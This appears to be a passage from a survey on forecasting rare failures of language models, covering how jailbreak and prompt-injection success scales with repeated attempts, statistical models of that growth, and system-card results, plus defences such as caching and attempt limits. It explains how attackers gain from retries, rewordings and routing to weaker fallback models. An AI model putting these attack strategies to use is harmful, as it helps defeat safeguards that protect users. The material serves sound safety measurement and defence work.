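A small change in the mix of queries can matter a lot. If two in every million queries are of a new and very risky kind, the distribution hardly changes, but a deployment of a million queries will probably include at least one of them. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test included only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment included only the others, the typical forecast error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

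Pernice and Aranguri also suggest that the straight line may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour. The same model could then have a different line for each set of prompts, so a forecast shouldn't be treated as a property of the model alone.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by defining the prompt distribution explicitly. Its method, RareTrap, generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates more prompts with results at least that severe, and repeats. This produces the rare behaviour itself, so there is no need to extrapolate to it. The probability of reaching the final level of severity is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If a tenth of prompts pass at each of three stages, for example, the probability is 0.001.

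Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap on excessively long output in 12 models and on repetitive output in 10 of them. The probabilities of these behaviours varied substantially between prompt distributions and between models. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour would occur in deployment.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

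Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't seen in training.

Without a safeguard, the model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without it, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the training signals that would lower a query's risk score. Another version, which aims to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. This kind of training requires many examples of the risky queries, so it doesn't help with types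 of failure nobody has thought of.

### A forecast is not a confidence bound

A certified 95% bound is too low in at most 5% of tests on random queries, no matter how p(x) varies between queries. The forecast is a single best guess with no such guarantee, and it was too low 34% of the time in the main worst-query experiments. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates for future work. An error range calculated from the ten scores would account for noise in the fit, but not for a bend in the tail or a separate kind of failure.

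In the worked example, if the 999 test queries and n deployment queries come from the same distribution, each query is equally likely to be the riskiest. The chance that the riskiest is in the deployment is then n/(n + 999), which is below 5% only if n is 52 or less. Without assumptions about the tail, the highest p(x) in the test is therefore a valid 95% upper limit for only the next 52 queries. For 100,000 queries, the chance that at least one will exceed it is 99%, and we can't estimate by how much from the data alone.

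The 19% forecast relies on an assumption to fill that gap. A high forecast can still justify delaying a release or looking for the queries responsible, since a developer doesn't need certainty to investigate. A low forecast is weaker evidence of safety, because a hidden type of failure wouldn't change it.

Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method after release, when an operator could keep measuring p(x) on real queries and update the line. If the riskiest queries start to fall well above the line, the original forecast was too low, and the operator might learn this before the model produces a harmful output.

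## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

The chance that a single query produces no failures falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A query with a p(x) of 0.01 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance in 1,000. Averaged over many harmful queries, this chance falls much more slowly.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how attack success grew over as many as 10,000 attempts. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. For each attempt, they randomly varied the request and sampled one output, so both the input and the output changed between attempts. A language model graded the outputs, and the researchers read every output it flagged.

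The success rates roughly followed a power law:

−log R(k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

R(k) is the attack success rate at k attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When R(k) is close to 1, −log R(k) is almost the same as 1 − R(k), the share of queries for which every attempt has failed. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides this share by the same factor, which is about 2 when b is 0.3.

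For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a = 3.436 and b = 0.312. These values give a success rate of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000, while Hughes and colleagues measured 41% and 78%. If all 159 requests had been equally risky, the measured rate of 41% at 100 attempts would have risen to 99.5% at 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues also tested how well the power law forecasts attack success. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and GPT-4o's curve showed signs of growing faster than a power law.

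Some other curves levelled off, but the researchers attribute this to their procedure. They stopped attacking a request once the grader flagged an output. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as clean even though the remaining attempts were never made.

### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the requests one by one and found that each followed an exponential curve. The power law comes from averaging curves with very different rates.

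For example, suppose p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries. The average of (1 − p)^k is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so about one query in 1,000 is still clean after 1,000 attempts. This average follows a power law with an exponent of 1, although each query's own chance of staying clean falls exponentially.

More generally, after k attempts, most queries with p(x) well above 1/k have failed, and most with p(x) well below 1/k are still clean, so the clean share is roughly the share of queries with p(x) below 1/k. If the density of p(x) across queries is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, that share is about (C/b) × k^(−b).

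Schaeffer and colleagues prove the exact version for large k:

−log R(k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The proof starts from the clean share, the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density. For large k, only values of p around 1/k or smaller contribute much, and for these (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives a factor of k^(−b) and leaves the integral of u^(b−1) × e^(−u), which is the definition of Γ(b).

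They also prove the converse. If −log R(k) follows a power law with exponent b for large k, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). This result holds only if the density is well behaved near zero and no group of queries has a p(x) of exactly zero.

When b is below 1, many queries have a per-attempt success rate close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted b for six models under text attacks and found values from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. They suggest that so many datasets have this shape because benchmark designers deliberately include problems with a wide range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern like a power law. The value of b therefore depends on the choice of queries as well as on the model.

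Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so no very resistant requests slowed the rise in the average. Some of those successes may have been grading errors, because Hughes and colleagues report a final rate of 94% for their small Llama model after people checked the flagged responses.

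### Forecasting with a beta distribution

Feng and colleagues' SABER method forecasts R(k) from a small test. It assumes that p(x) follows a beta distribution across queries, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero, the density is proportional to p^(α−1), so Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem applies with b = α.

SABER estimates α and β from the number of failures for each query. If a query fails c times in n attempts, the probability of that result under the beta distribution is

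C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that can be written in terms of Γ. The method picks the α and β that make the results for all the queries together most probable. A query with no failures in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its p(x) is low, not that it is zero.

For large k, the forecast is

R(k) ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α)

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The average p(x) is then α/(α + β), or 9%, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69. After 100 attempts, the share of queries with no successful attack is 1.69 × 100^(−0.4) = 0.27, so the success rate is about 73%.

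| Attempts | Simple formula | Corrected formula | If every query had the average p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not usable | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 33% | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 96% | almost 100% |

The simple formula doesn't work for very small k, and at one attempt it gives a negative number. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which is k + 3.7 here.

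Attack success grows faster when α is larger. Ten times as many attempts reduce the clean share 2.5-fold when α is 0.4, but only 1.6-fold when α is 0.2. One passage in the SABER paper states that a larger α means slower growth, which contradicts the formula.

The version of SABER that usually worked best doesn't need β. It starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses α only to extend it:

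R(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/k)^α

### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each request's observed failure rate and k is the number of attempts.

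The simpler method is easy to beat because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail. The task was also easy in five of the 12 combinations, where the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which left little room for prediction errors.

An error of a fraction of a percentage point in the predicted success rate can be a large relative error in the clean share. In one combination, SABER predicted a success rate of 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%, so the predicted clean share was about ten times the true one (0.29% versus 0.03%). SABER underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two, which suggests that the clean share often fell faster than the fitted power law predicted.

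The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text variations from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt. By 15 attempts, the random variations were ahead. At 1,000, they had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to one of the graders. Extra attempts help an attack less when its successes are concentrated on a few requests.

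SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These numbers are close to the 200 attempts used to make the predictions, so they are a weaker check than the forecasts for 1,000 attempts.

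### Forecasts from very small tests

Kazdan and colleagues had already used the same beta-binomial fit in 2025 to predict R(k) for k up to 1,000 from only one to 100 samples per query. They also found several problems with the usual method of fitting a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

The points on the graph aren't independent, because the tester calculates R(1), R(2) and so on from the same samples. For a single query with some failures and some clean samples, any one of these estimates determines all the others. The points also differ in precision, which ordinary regression doesn't account for.

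A small test may also cover only a part of the curve that doesn't predict the rest. Suppose the clean share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger until about 16 attempts, after which the second is larger. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a clean share of 0.06% at 10,000 attempts. The true value is 1.6%, nearly 30 times as high.

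Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on data for programming, mathematics and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded samples for each of 100 to 200 problems. Their method gave the most accurate predictions overall, while straight-line regression often predicted success rates above 100%. But the regression they describe fits a power law to the success rate itself. Hughes and colleagues fitted one to −log R(k), which can't give a rate above 100%, so the comparison isn't direct evidence against the Hughes fit.

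At each step, the method samples the query with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This puts most of the samples on the queries that matter for large k. For a simple estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of samples for a query is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2k−1), which is highest when p is 1/(2k). To predict R(1000), a tester would ideally concentrate on queries with a p(x) of around 0.0005. The method's sampling rule helped in simulations with a few very resistant queries, but the researchers couldn't isolate its benefit in the real data.

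More samples per query wouldn't necessarily make the forecast correct. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the estimate converges to the best-fitting beta distribution, and that the real distribution may have a different shape. They also couldn't measure p(x) below about 0.0001 with their data, so they couldn't check the fit for more resistant queries.

### A crossover to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that strong attacks can change the form of the curve. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an attack algorithm had added text. For large k, their formula for the clean share is

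1 − R(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

This is a power law when μ is zero. If μ is positive, the exponential factor dominates after about 1/μ attempts. For example, with μ at 0.01, the factor is 0.37 at 100 attempts and 0.00005 at 1,000.

The constant μ is positive when p(x) has a floor above zero, so that even the safest query fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ). Halder and colleagues prove that this formula holds if the density of p(x) just above the floor follows a power law. When the floor is zero, the formula reduces to the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

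The experiments broadly fit this account. The clean share followed a power law under plain requests but fell much faster under attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers built a simplified model of text generation, based on the physics of disordered magnets, to explain where a floor might come from. In this model, the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls outputs towards unsafe regions. A weak pull leaves some queries almost perfectly safe, but a strong one makes every query at least slightly unsafe. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is not evidence that real language models work this way, because the simplified model's language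 has only two symbols.

Grading errors could also put a floor under the measured p(x). If a grader randomly flags 0.1% of clean outputs as failures, every query appears to have a p(x) of at least 0.001. The measured clean share would then fall exponentially after about 1,000 attempts, even if the true share followed a power law.

### The case for a drifting exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. It models p(x) as log-normal across queries, so log p(x) follows a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted median of p(x) is about 1.2%, and a change of one standard deviation in log p(x) multiplies or divides p(x) by nearly 6.

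A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant queries than any power law. On a log-log graph, the share of queries that have resisted all k attempts therefore falls more and more steeply instead of settling into a straight line. A power law can appear to fit a small range of k, but the fitted exponent rises as the range moves to larger k.

Biroli tested this on 400 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. For two Qwen models, the log-normal model was fitted to results from up to 100 variations of each request, then used to predict the clean share at up to 10,000 variations. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. The log-normal model also did better with a stricter grader and on requests it hadn't been fitted to.

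The local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 at several hundred. The low starting value is consistent with a power law, because the local exponent also starts low under a beta distribution. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, it is 0.14 at two attempts and 0.39 at 100. It then levels off at 0.4, whereas Biroli found no levelling off.

The evidence is weaker than the forecast errors suggest. For the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 variations, when the clean share was about 0.1%, or less than half a request out of 400. Any comparison beyond that point therefore depends on the few most resistant requests. For the larger Qwen model, the forecasts diverged while more requests were still clean.

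The low forecasts from Hughes and colleagues and from SABER are consistent with power laws overestimating the number of very resistant queries, but a floor created by the model or the grader would also make the forecasts too low.

### Is the crossover real?

Biroli argues that the exponential crossover can come from using a limited number of queries. If every query in a finite set can fail, the lowest p(x) in the set, p, is above zero. After enough attempts, the query with that lowest value accounts for nearly all of the remaining clean share, which then falls exponentially, like that query's own chance of staying clean. The crossover happens at around 1/p attempts. This could also explain the Llama 3 8B exception.

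To test the idea, Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests. The larger the subset, the more attempts it took for the curve to become exponential. A true floor would stay in the same place however many requests the tester added.

The point at which the change occurred also depended on the grader. For the smaller Qwen model, it occurred at around 100 variations with a lenient grader but had not occurred by 10,000 with a stricter one. People who checked a sample of the outputs agreed with only 14% of the lenient grader's flags, compared with 79% of the stricter one's.

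These results don't rule out the floor that Halder and colleagues propose. Biroli mostly made variations by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, and checked the results using changes to the text. Halder and colleagues used algorithmically optimized text, which Biroli's model isn't meant to cover. A strong attack raises p(x) for most queries, so under both explanations the curve should become exponential sooner. To decide between them, someone could repeat the optimized attacks with many more queries and see whether the curve becomes exponential at a different point.

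### Variations and completions

Biroli separates new variations of a request from repeated outputs for the same variation. If an attacker tries N variations and draws M completions (outputs) for each, the success rate is

R(N, M) = E_x[1 − (E_v[(1 − p(x, v))^M])^N]

Here p(x, v) is the chance that one completion fails for variation v of query x. The average over variations, E_v, is the chance that none of the M completions of a random variation fails. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that no completion fails across all N variations.

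For example, suppose a query fails 1% of the time on average, and a tester draws 100 outputs. The result depends on how the risk is spread across variations:

| Test | Every variation fails 1% of the time | One variation in 100 always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variations, 1 completion each | 63% | 63% |
| 10 variations, 10 completions each | 63% | 9.6% |
| 1 variation, 100 completions | 63% | 1% |

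With one completion per variation, only the average matters, and R(N, 1) is the ordinary R(k). With more completions per variation, differences between variations lower the success rate, just as differences between queries do.

When Hughes and colleagues resampled prompt variations that had succeeded once, about 20% of the new outputs were harmful. This is much higher than the average for all variations, so some variations are clearly more likely to succeed than others, but few work every time.

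Biroli measured success rates with 100 variations of each request and 300 completions per variation. The log-normal model has five parameters: the average and spread of each request's basic resistance, the average and spread of its sensitivity to variations, and the correlation between the two. It reproduced the success rates for up to 100 variations and 100 completions with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each request separately, with 800 parameters in total, gave an average error of 3.4 points.

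### The queries that decide the curve

All these forecasts depend on the left tail of the distribution, the queries with the lowest p(x), which a small test hardly measures. For example, in the beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 12% of queries have a p(x) below 0.001. The table leaves the other 88% unchanged and compares three assumptions about this 12%: that they follow the beta distribution, that they all have a p(x) of 0.0003, or that they can never fail.

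| Attempts per query | Beta distribution | All at 0.0003 | All at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.8% | 86.7% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| 100,000 | 98.3% | almost 100% | 88.0% |

The three assumptions give nearly identical success rates at 100 attempts. About 19 of 159 queries would belong to the resistant group, and usually at most one of them would fail in the first 100 attempts under any of the assumptions. In the long run, though, the clean share falls as a power law under the first assumption, falls exponentially under the second, and stops falling under the third.

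All the fitted formulas assume that no query has a p(x) of exactly zero. Such queries would keep R(k) below 100% however large k becomes. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request, but extending their power law can't test this, because the formula approaches 100% whatever the data. Biroli found that, under stricter grading, the attack never succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests. The log-normal fit assumes that these requests have a low but positive p(x).

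The softmax function gives every token some probability, so in principle p(x) is above zero whenever a failing output exists. But many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make p(x) exactly zero, and a filter that blocks a request every time makes failure on that request impossible. A p(x) of 10⁻¹² would also look like zero in any feasible test.

The best way to learn about the tail is to sample further from the queries that have not yet failed. In the example, about 42 of the 159 queries would have no failures after 100 attempts. Sampling only those up to 10,000 times each would take about 420,000 outputs, compared with 1.6 million for the whole set. On average, about seven queries would still have no failures under the beta distribution, one if the resistant queries all had a failure rate of 0.0003 per attempt, and 19 if they could never fail.

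## What attackers gain by trying again

A certified bound on μ, the average failure rate per sample, applies to queries drawn at random from the test distribution, but an attacker chooses which query to send. Suppose a test of ordinary traffic shows that μ is at most 0.001. A query that makes up one in 10,000 of that traffic could still fail every time, because it would add only 0.0001 to the average. A query that never appears in ordinary traffic adds nothing to the average, so the bound does not limit its failure rate.

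The attacker also sees each result and can stop at the first success. An operator who finds one harmful answer among 1,000 records a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker with the same results has obtained a harmful answer and lost only the effort spent on the 999 refusals. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

### Repeating, rewording and adapting

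The simplest attack is to send the same query repeatedly. The chance of at least one failure in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, which is at most k × p(x). A tester can bound this chance by sampling that exact query. For example, if 3,000 samples contain no failures, p(x) is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence, so ten attempts produce at least one failure at most 1% of the time. A tester who doesn't know which query the attacker will send can measure R(k) over a set of harmful goals. But R(k) is an average, and an attacker who can choose the goal may pick one with a high p(x).

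An attacker can also reword the request before each attempt. If each wording is a random draw from a fixed source, such as a program that makes random changes to the text, the same formula applies, with p(x) averaged over wordings. The resulting bound holds only for that source. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker using another source could succeed much more often.

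An adaptive attacker uses each answer to write the next prompt, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. An average failure rate doesn't limit this attacker's chance of success, but a worst-case rate does. If every prompt the attacker could send has a failure probability of at most p_max, each attempt produces no failure with probability at least 1 − p_max, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then at most 1 − (1 − p_max)^k. However, random testing can't certify p_max, because a test with no failures doesn't rule out a rare prompt that always causes one.

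A tester can instead run one adaptive attacker for the full k attempts on each of N random goals. If it never succeeds, its success rate within k attempts on such goals is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence, but a more skilled attacker would have to be tested separately.

### Published success rates by number of attempts

Most of the published figures on how attack success changes with the number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. The figures come mainly from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its tests of each model. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 didn't include such figures.

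The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that expert testers had written for a competition. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. Each attempt uses an attack from this collection, so the attacker doesn't learn from Opus 4.5's answers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

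Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. In a coding test of the same model, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts. An attempt is probably one try by Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks over time, since Anthropic used Shade for the same kind of test on earlier and later models.

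Newer Claude models succumbed to so few of the stored attacks in the collection used for Opus 4.5 that Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. Gray Swan built the replacement together with other model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The first version had 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic used an enlarged version, with 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios, for Claude Fable 5.1. (The company released that model's successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026.)

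The last column of the table shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured success | Equal, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Stored attack | 4.7% at 1; 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 | 38% at 10; 99% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, no extended reasoning | Try by Shade | 0.7% at 1; 17.5% at 200 | 75% at 200 |
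| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Probably a try by Shade | 17.8% at 1; 78.6% at 200 | practically 100% at 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stored attack | 3.1% at 1; 20.0% at 15 | 38% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stored attack | 0.2% at 1; 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stored attack, enlarged collection | 0.07% at 1; 0.7% at 10; 1.0% at 15 | 0.7% at 10; 1.0% at 15 |

The 0.07% for Fable 5.1 comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, and the card rounds it to 0.1%. The Claude models in the table ran without special protection against prompt injection, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran on its public service, which may include such protection.

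The rows for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 aren't directly comparable either. On the enlarged collection, Opus 5's rates were 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15 attempts, about twice its earlier figures. The test setup also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

### What the gap suggests

If 100 attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, all of them would fail in only 0.8% of cases. Against Opus 4.5, all 100 failed in 37% of cases. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Successes would then be concentrated in the easy scenarios, where repeated successes don't raise the share of scenarios with at least one success.

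The published rates don't reveal how resistant the hard scenarios are. Here are two hypothetical models that both come close to the three figures for Opus 4.5:

| Attempts | 63% of scenarios fail 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 59% of scenarios fail 7.9% of the time, the rest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% | 85% |

Under the first model, an attacker gains nothing by continuing after 100 attempts, while under the second, another 900 attempts succeed in more than half of the scenarios where the first 100 failed. The three published rates do not favour either model.

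Attempts that depend on each other can produce the same gap, so it doesn't prove that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If an attacker's 100 attempts are all slight changes to one text, they tend to succeed or fail together and may amount to only a few independent attempts. The success rate would then grow slowly even if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

Chance also matters in small tests. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 of 14, and Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 95%, and the scenarios weren't chosen at random, which adds further uncertainty. Still, if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have broken 98% of scenarios within 20 attempts, so three scenarios that survived 200 would be hard to explain by chance.

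The later system cards give better evidence, because they report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

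The attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 13, so the 0.54% average describes none of them. The reason for the difference is unclear, since Shade may have found one effective attack for the vulnerable scenario and kept using versions of it. An operator whose product resembles that scenario should still plan for a 7.5% success rate.

For Fable 5.1, the measured rates almost exactly match those expected from equal, independent attempts. But with only five successes, 15 attempts are too few to show whether the risk is evenly spread across scenarios. If the runs were divided equally among the 37 scenarios and all five successes came from one of them, the estimated rate at 15 attempts would be about 0.9%, compared with 1.05% if the successes were spread out.

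### Better attackers and better use of attempts

All of these rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 compares the two versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario and no special protection:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, older attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | Scenarios broken, older attacker | Scenarios broken, stronger attacker |
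|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

No statistical analysis of the older attacker's results would have predicted the jump from 2.68% to 90.93%. A confidence interval covers random variation in one attacker's results, and the next attacker isn't a draw from the same distribution. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because both versions of Shade trained on the scenarios they were later tested on. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system.

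The results also depend on which model answers. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect certain risky topics, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, they did this for about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An attacker faces the whole system, so the relevant p(x) includes the chance of reaching a weaker component.

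Attackers can also divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and drawing more outputs from the prompts they have already found. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* compares these two uses. Many published attacks devote nearly all their computation to the prompt and then draw a single greedy output. For one well-known attack, that output takes less than 0.01% of the computation, so drawing a few more would add very little to the total.

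The researchers tested five existing attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. In the best cases, dividing the computation between improving the prompt and sampling outputs raised success rates by 37 percentage points for the same total computation, or could match the usual success rate with 100 times less. The best division depends on the model. A vulnerable model may give a harmful output after little work on the prompt. For a robust model, p(x), the chance that a sampled output is harmful, may start so low that sampling isn't worthwhile until the prompt has improved a lot.

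Testers who try an attack and check only one greedy output can overestimate a model's safety. Sampling more outputs sometimes also changed how models ranked by safety. The measured gains depend on an automatic grader, which can make more mistakes as the number of outputs grows.

### How small the chance per attempt must be

Suppose a defender wants R(k) to stay below 1%. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, solving 1 − (1 − p)^k = 0.01 gives

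p = 1 − 0.99^(1/k)

which is about 0.01/k.

| Attempts | Highest acceptable p | Clean samples needed to certify it for one query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | about 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000001 | about 30 million |

If the risk varies between goals, keeping the average μ below these values is still enough, because R(k) is at most kμ. A higher average can also meet the target if a few goals account for nearly all the failures, but an attacker who wanted one of those goals would then be much more likely to succeed than average.

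By the same inequality, R(k) stays below about 1% for up to five attempts against Opus 5, which has a single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the first stored collection, and for up to about 14 against Fable 5.1, which has a rate of 0.07%. Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% is above 1% on the first attempt, so no limit on attempts could have met the target.

### Greedy decoding and stored answers

A defender can try to make repeated attempts useless by using fully deterministic greedy decoding, so that the same query always returns the same output and the success rate stays at its single-attempt value. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, this would have prevented nearly all of the successes that repeated sampling produced from Llama-3.1-8B, if the attacker only repeated the exact queries. But setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to make a system deterministic, and providers of some recent models don't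 allow that setting.

Attackers can get around greedy decoding by rewording their query. With greedy decoding, each wording either always produces a harmful output or never does, but attackers can still try as many wordings as before. If 1% of an attacker's wordings lead to a harmful output, 100 random wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Sampling 100 times from a single query with a per-sample failure rate p(x) of 1% gives the same chance of at least one harmful output.

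Determinism also makes a successful attack more useful. A prompt that works once will work every time, for anyone who has it, until the operator changes the system. With random sampling, a prompt that succeeds once may fail on most later tries, as Hughes and colleagues found. Determinism helps adaptive attackers too, because they can compare two prompts without random noise.

Storing answers has a similar effect without requiring deterministic software. The system saves its first answer to each query and returns that answer whenever someone repeats the query. The first answer is still a random draw that fails with probability p(x), but repeating the query gives an attacker no further chance of a failure.

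How well storing answers prevents retries depends on who shares the store. If each account has its own, an attacker with many accounts can get a new sample from each. For a query with a p(x) of 0.001, 1,000 accounts give a 63% chance of at least one failure. A store shared by all users prevents this, but if the first answer is harmful, everyone who sends that query receives it. The expected number of failures stays the same, but they occur in larger clusters.

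A shared store can also reveal one user's private information to another. It rarely applies to long conversations, because two people seldom have exactly the same context, and changing a single character is enough to make a query count as new. The operator could match queries by meaning instead of exact text, but then some users would get an answer to a slightly different question, and the attacker could look for wordings just different enough to count as new.

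### Limits on attempts

Another option is to limit the number of attempts per account. If p is 0.001, a limit of ten keeps the chance of success with one account at 1.0%. An attacker with 100 accounts has 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance. The limit therefore helps only to the extent that new accounts are expensive or difficult to get.

The operator also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Limiting all messages would affect ordinary users. Limiting only messages that a classifier flags as harmful lets the attacker send any number that the classifier misses. Limiting attempts at the same goal requires the system to recognize reworded versions of it, which is the same matching problem that arises with stored answers.

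Limits per account work even less well against prompt injection, because the attacker may not need an account. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes and it can affect every agent that summarizes it. Each agent belongs to a different user and receives only one attempt. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, independently for each agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one user is harmed. The operator would have to compare incoming material across accounts to notice the pattern.

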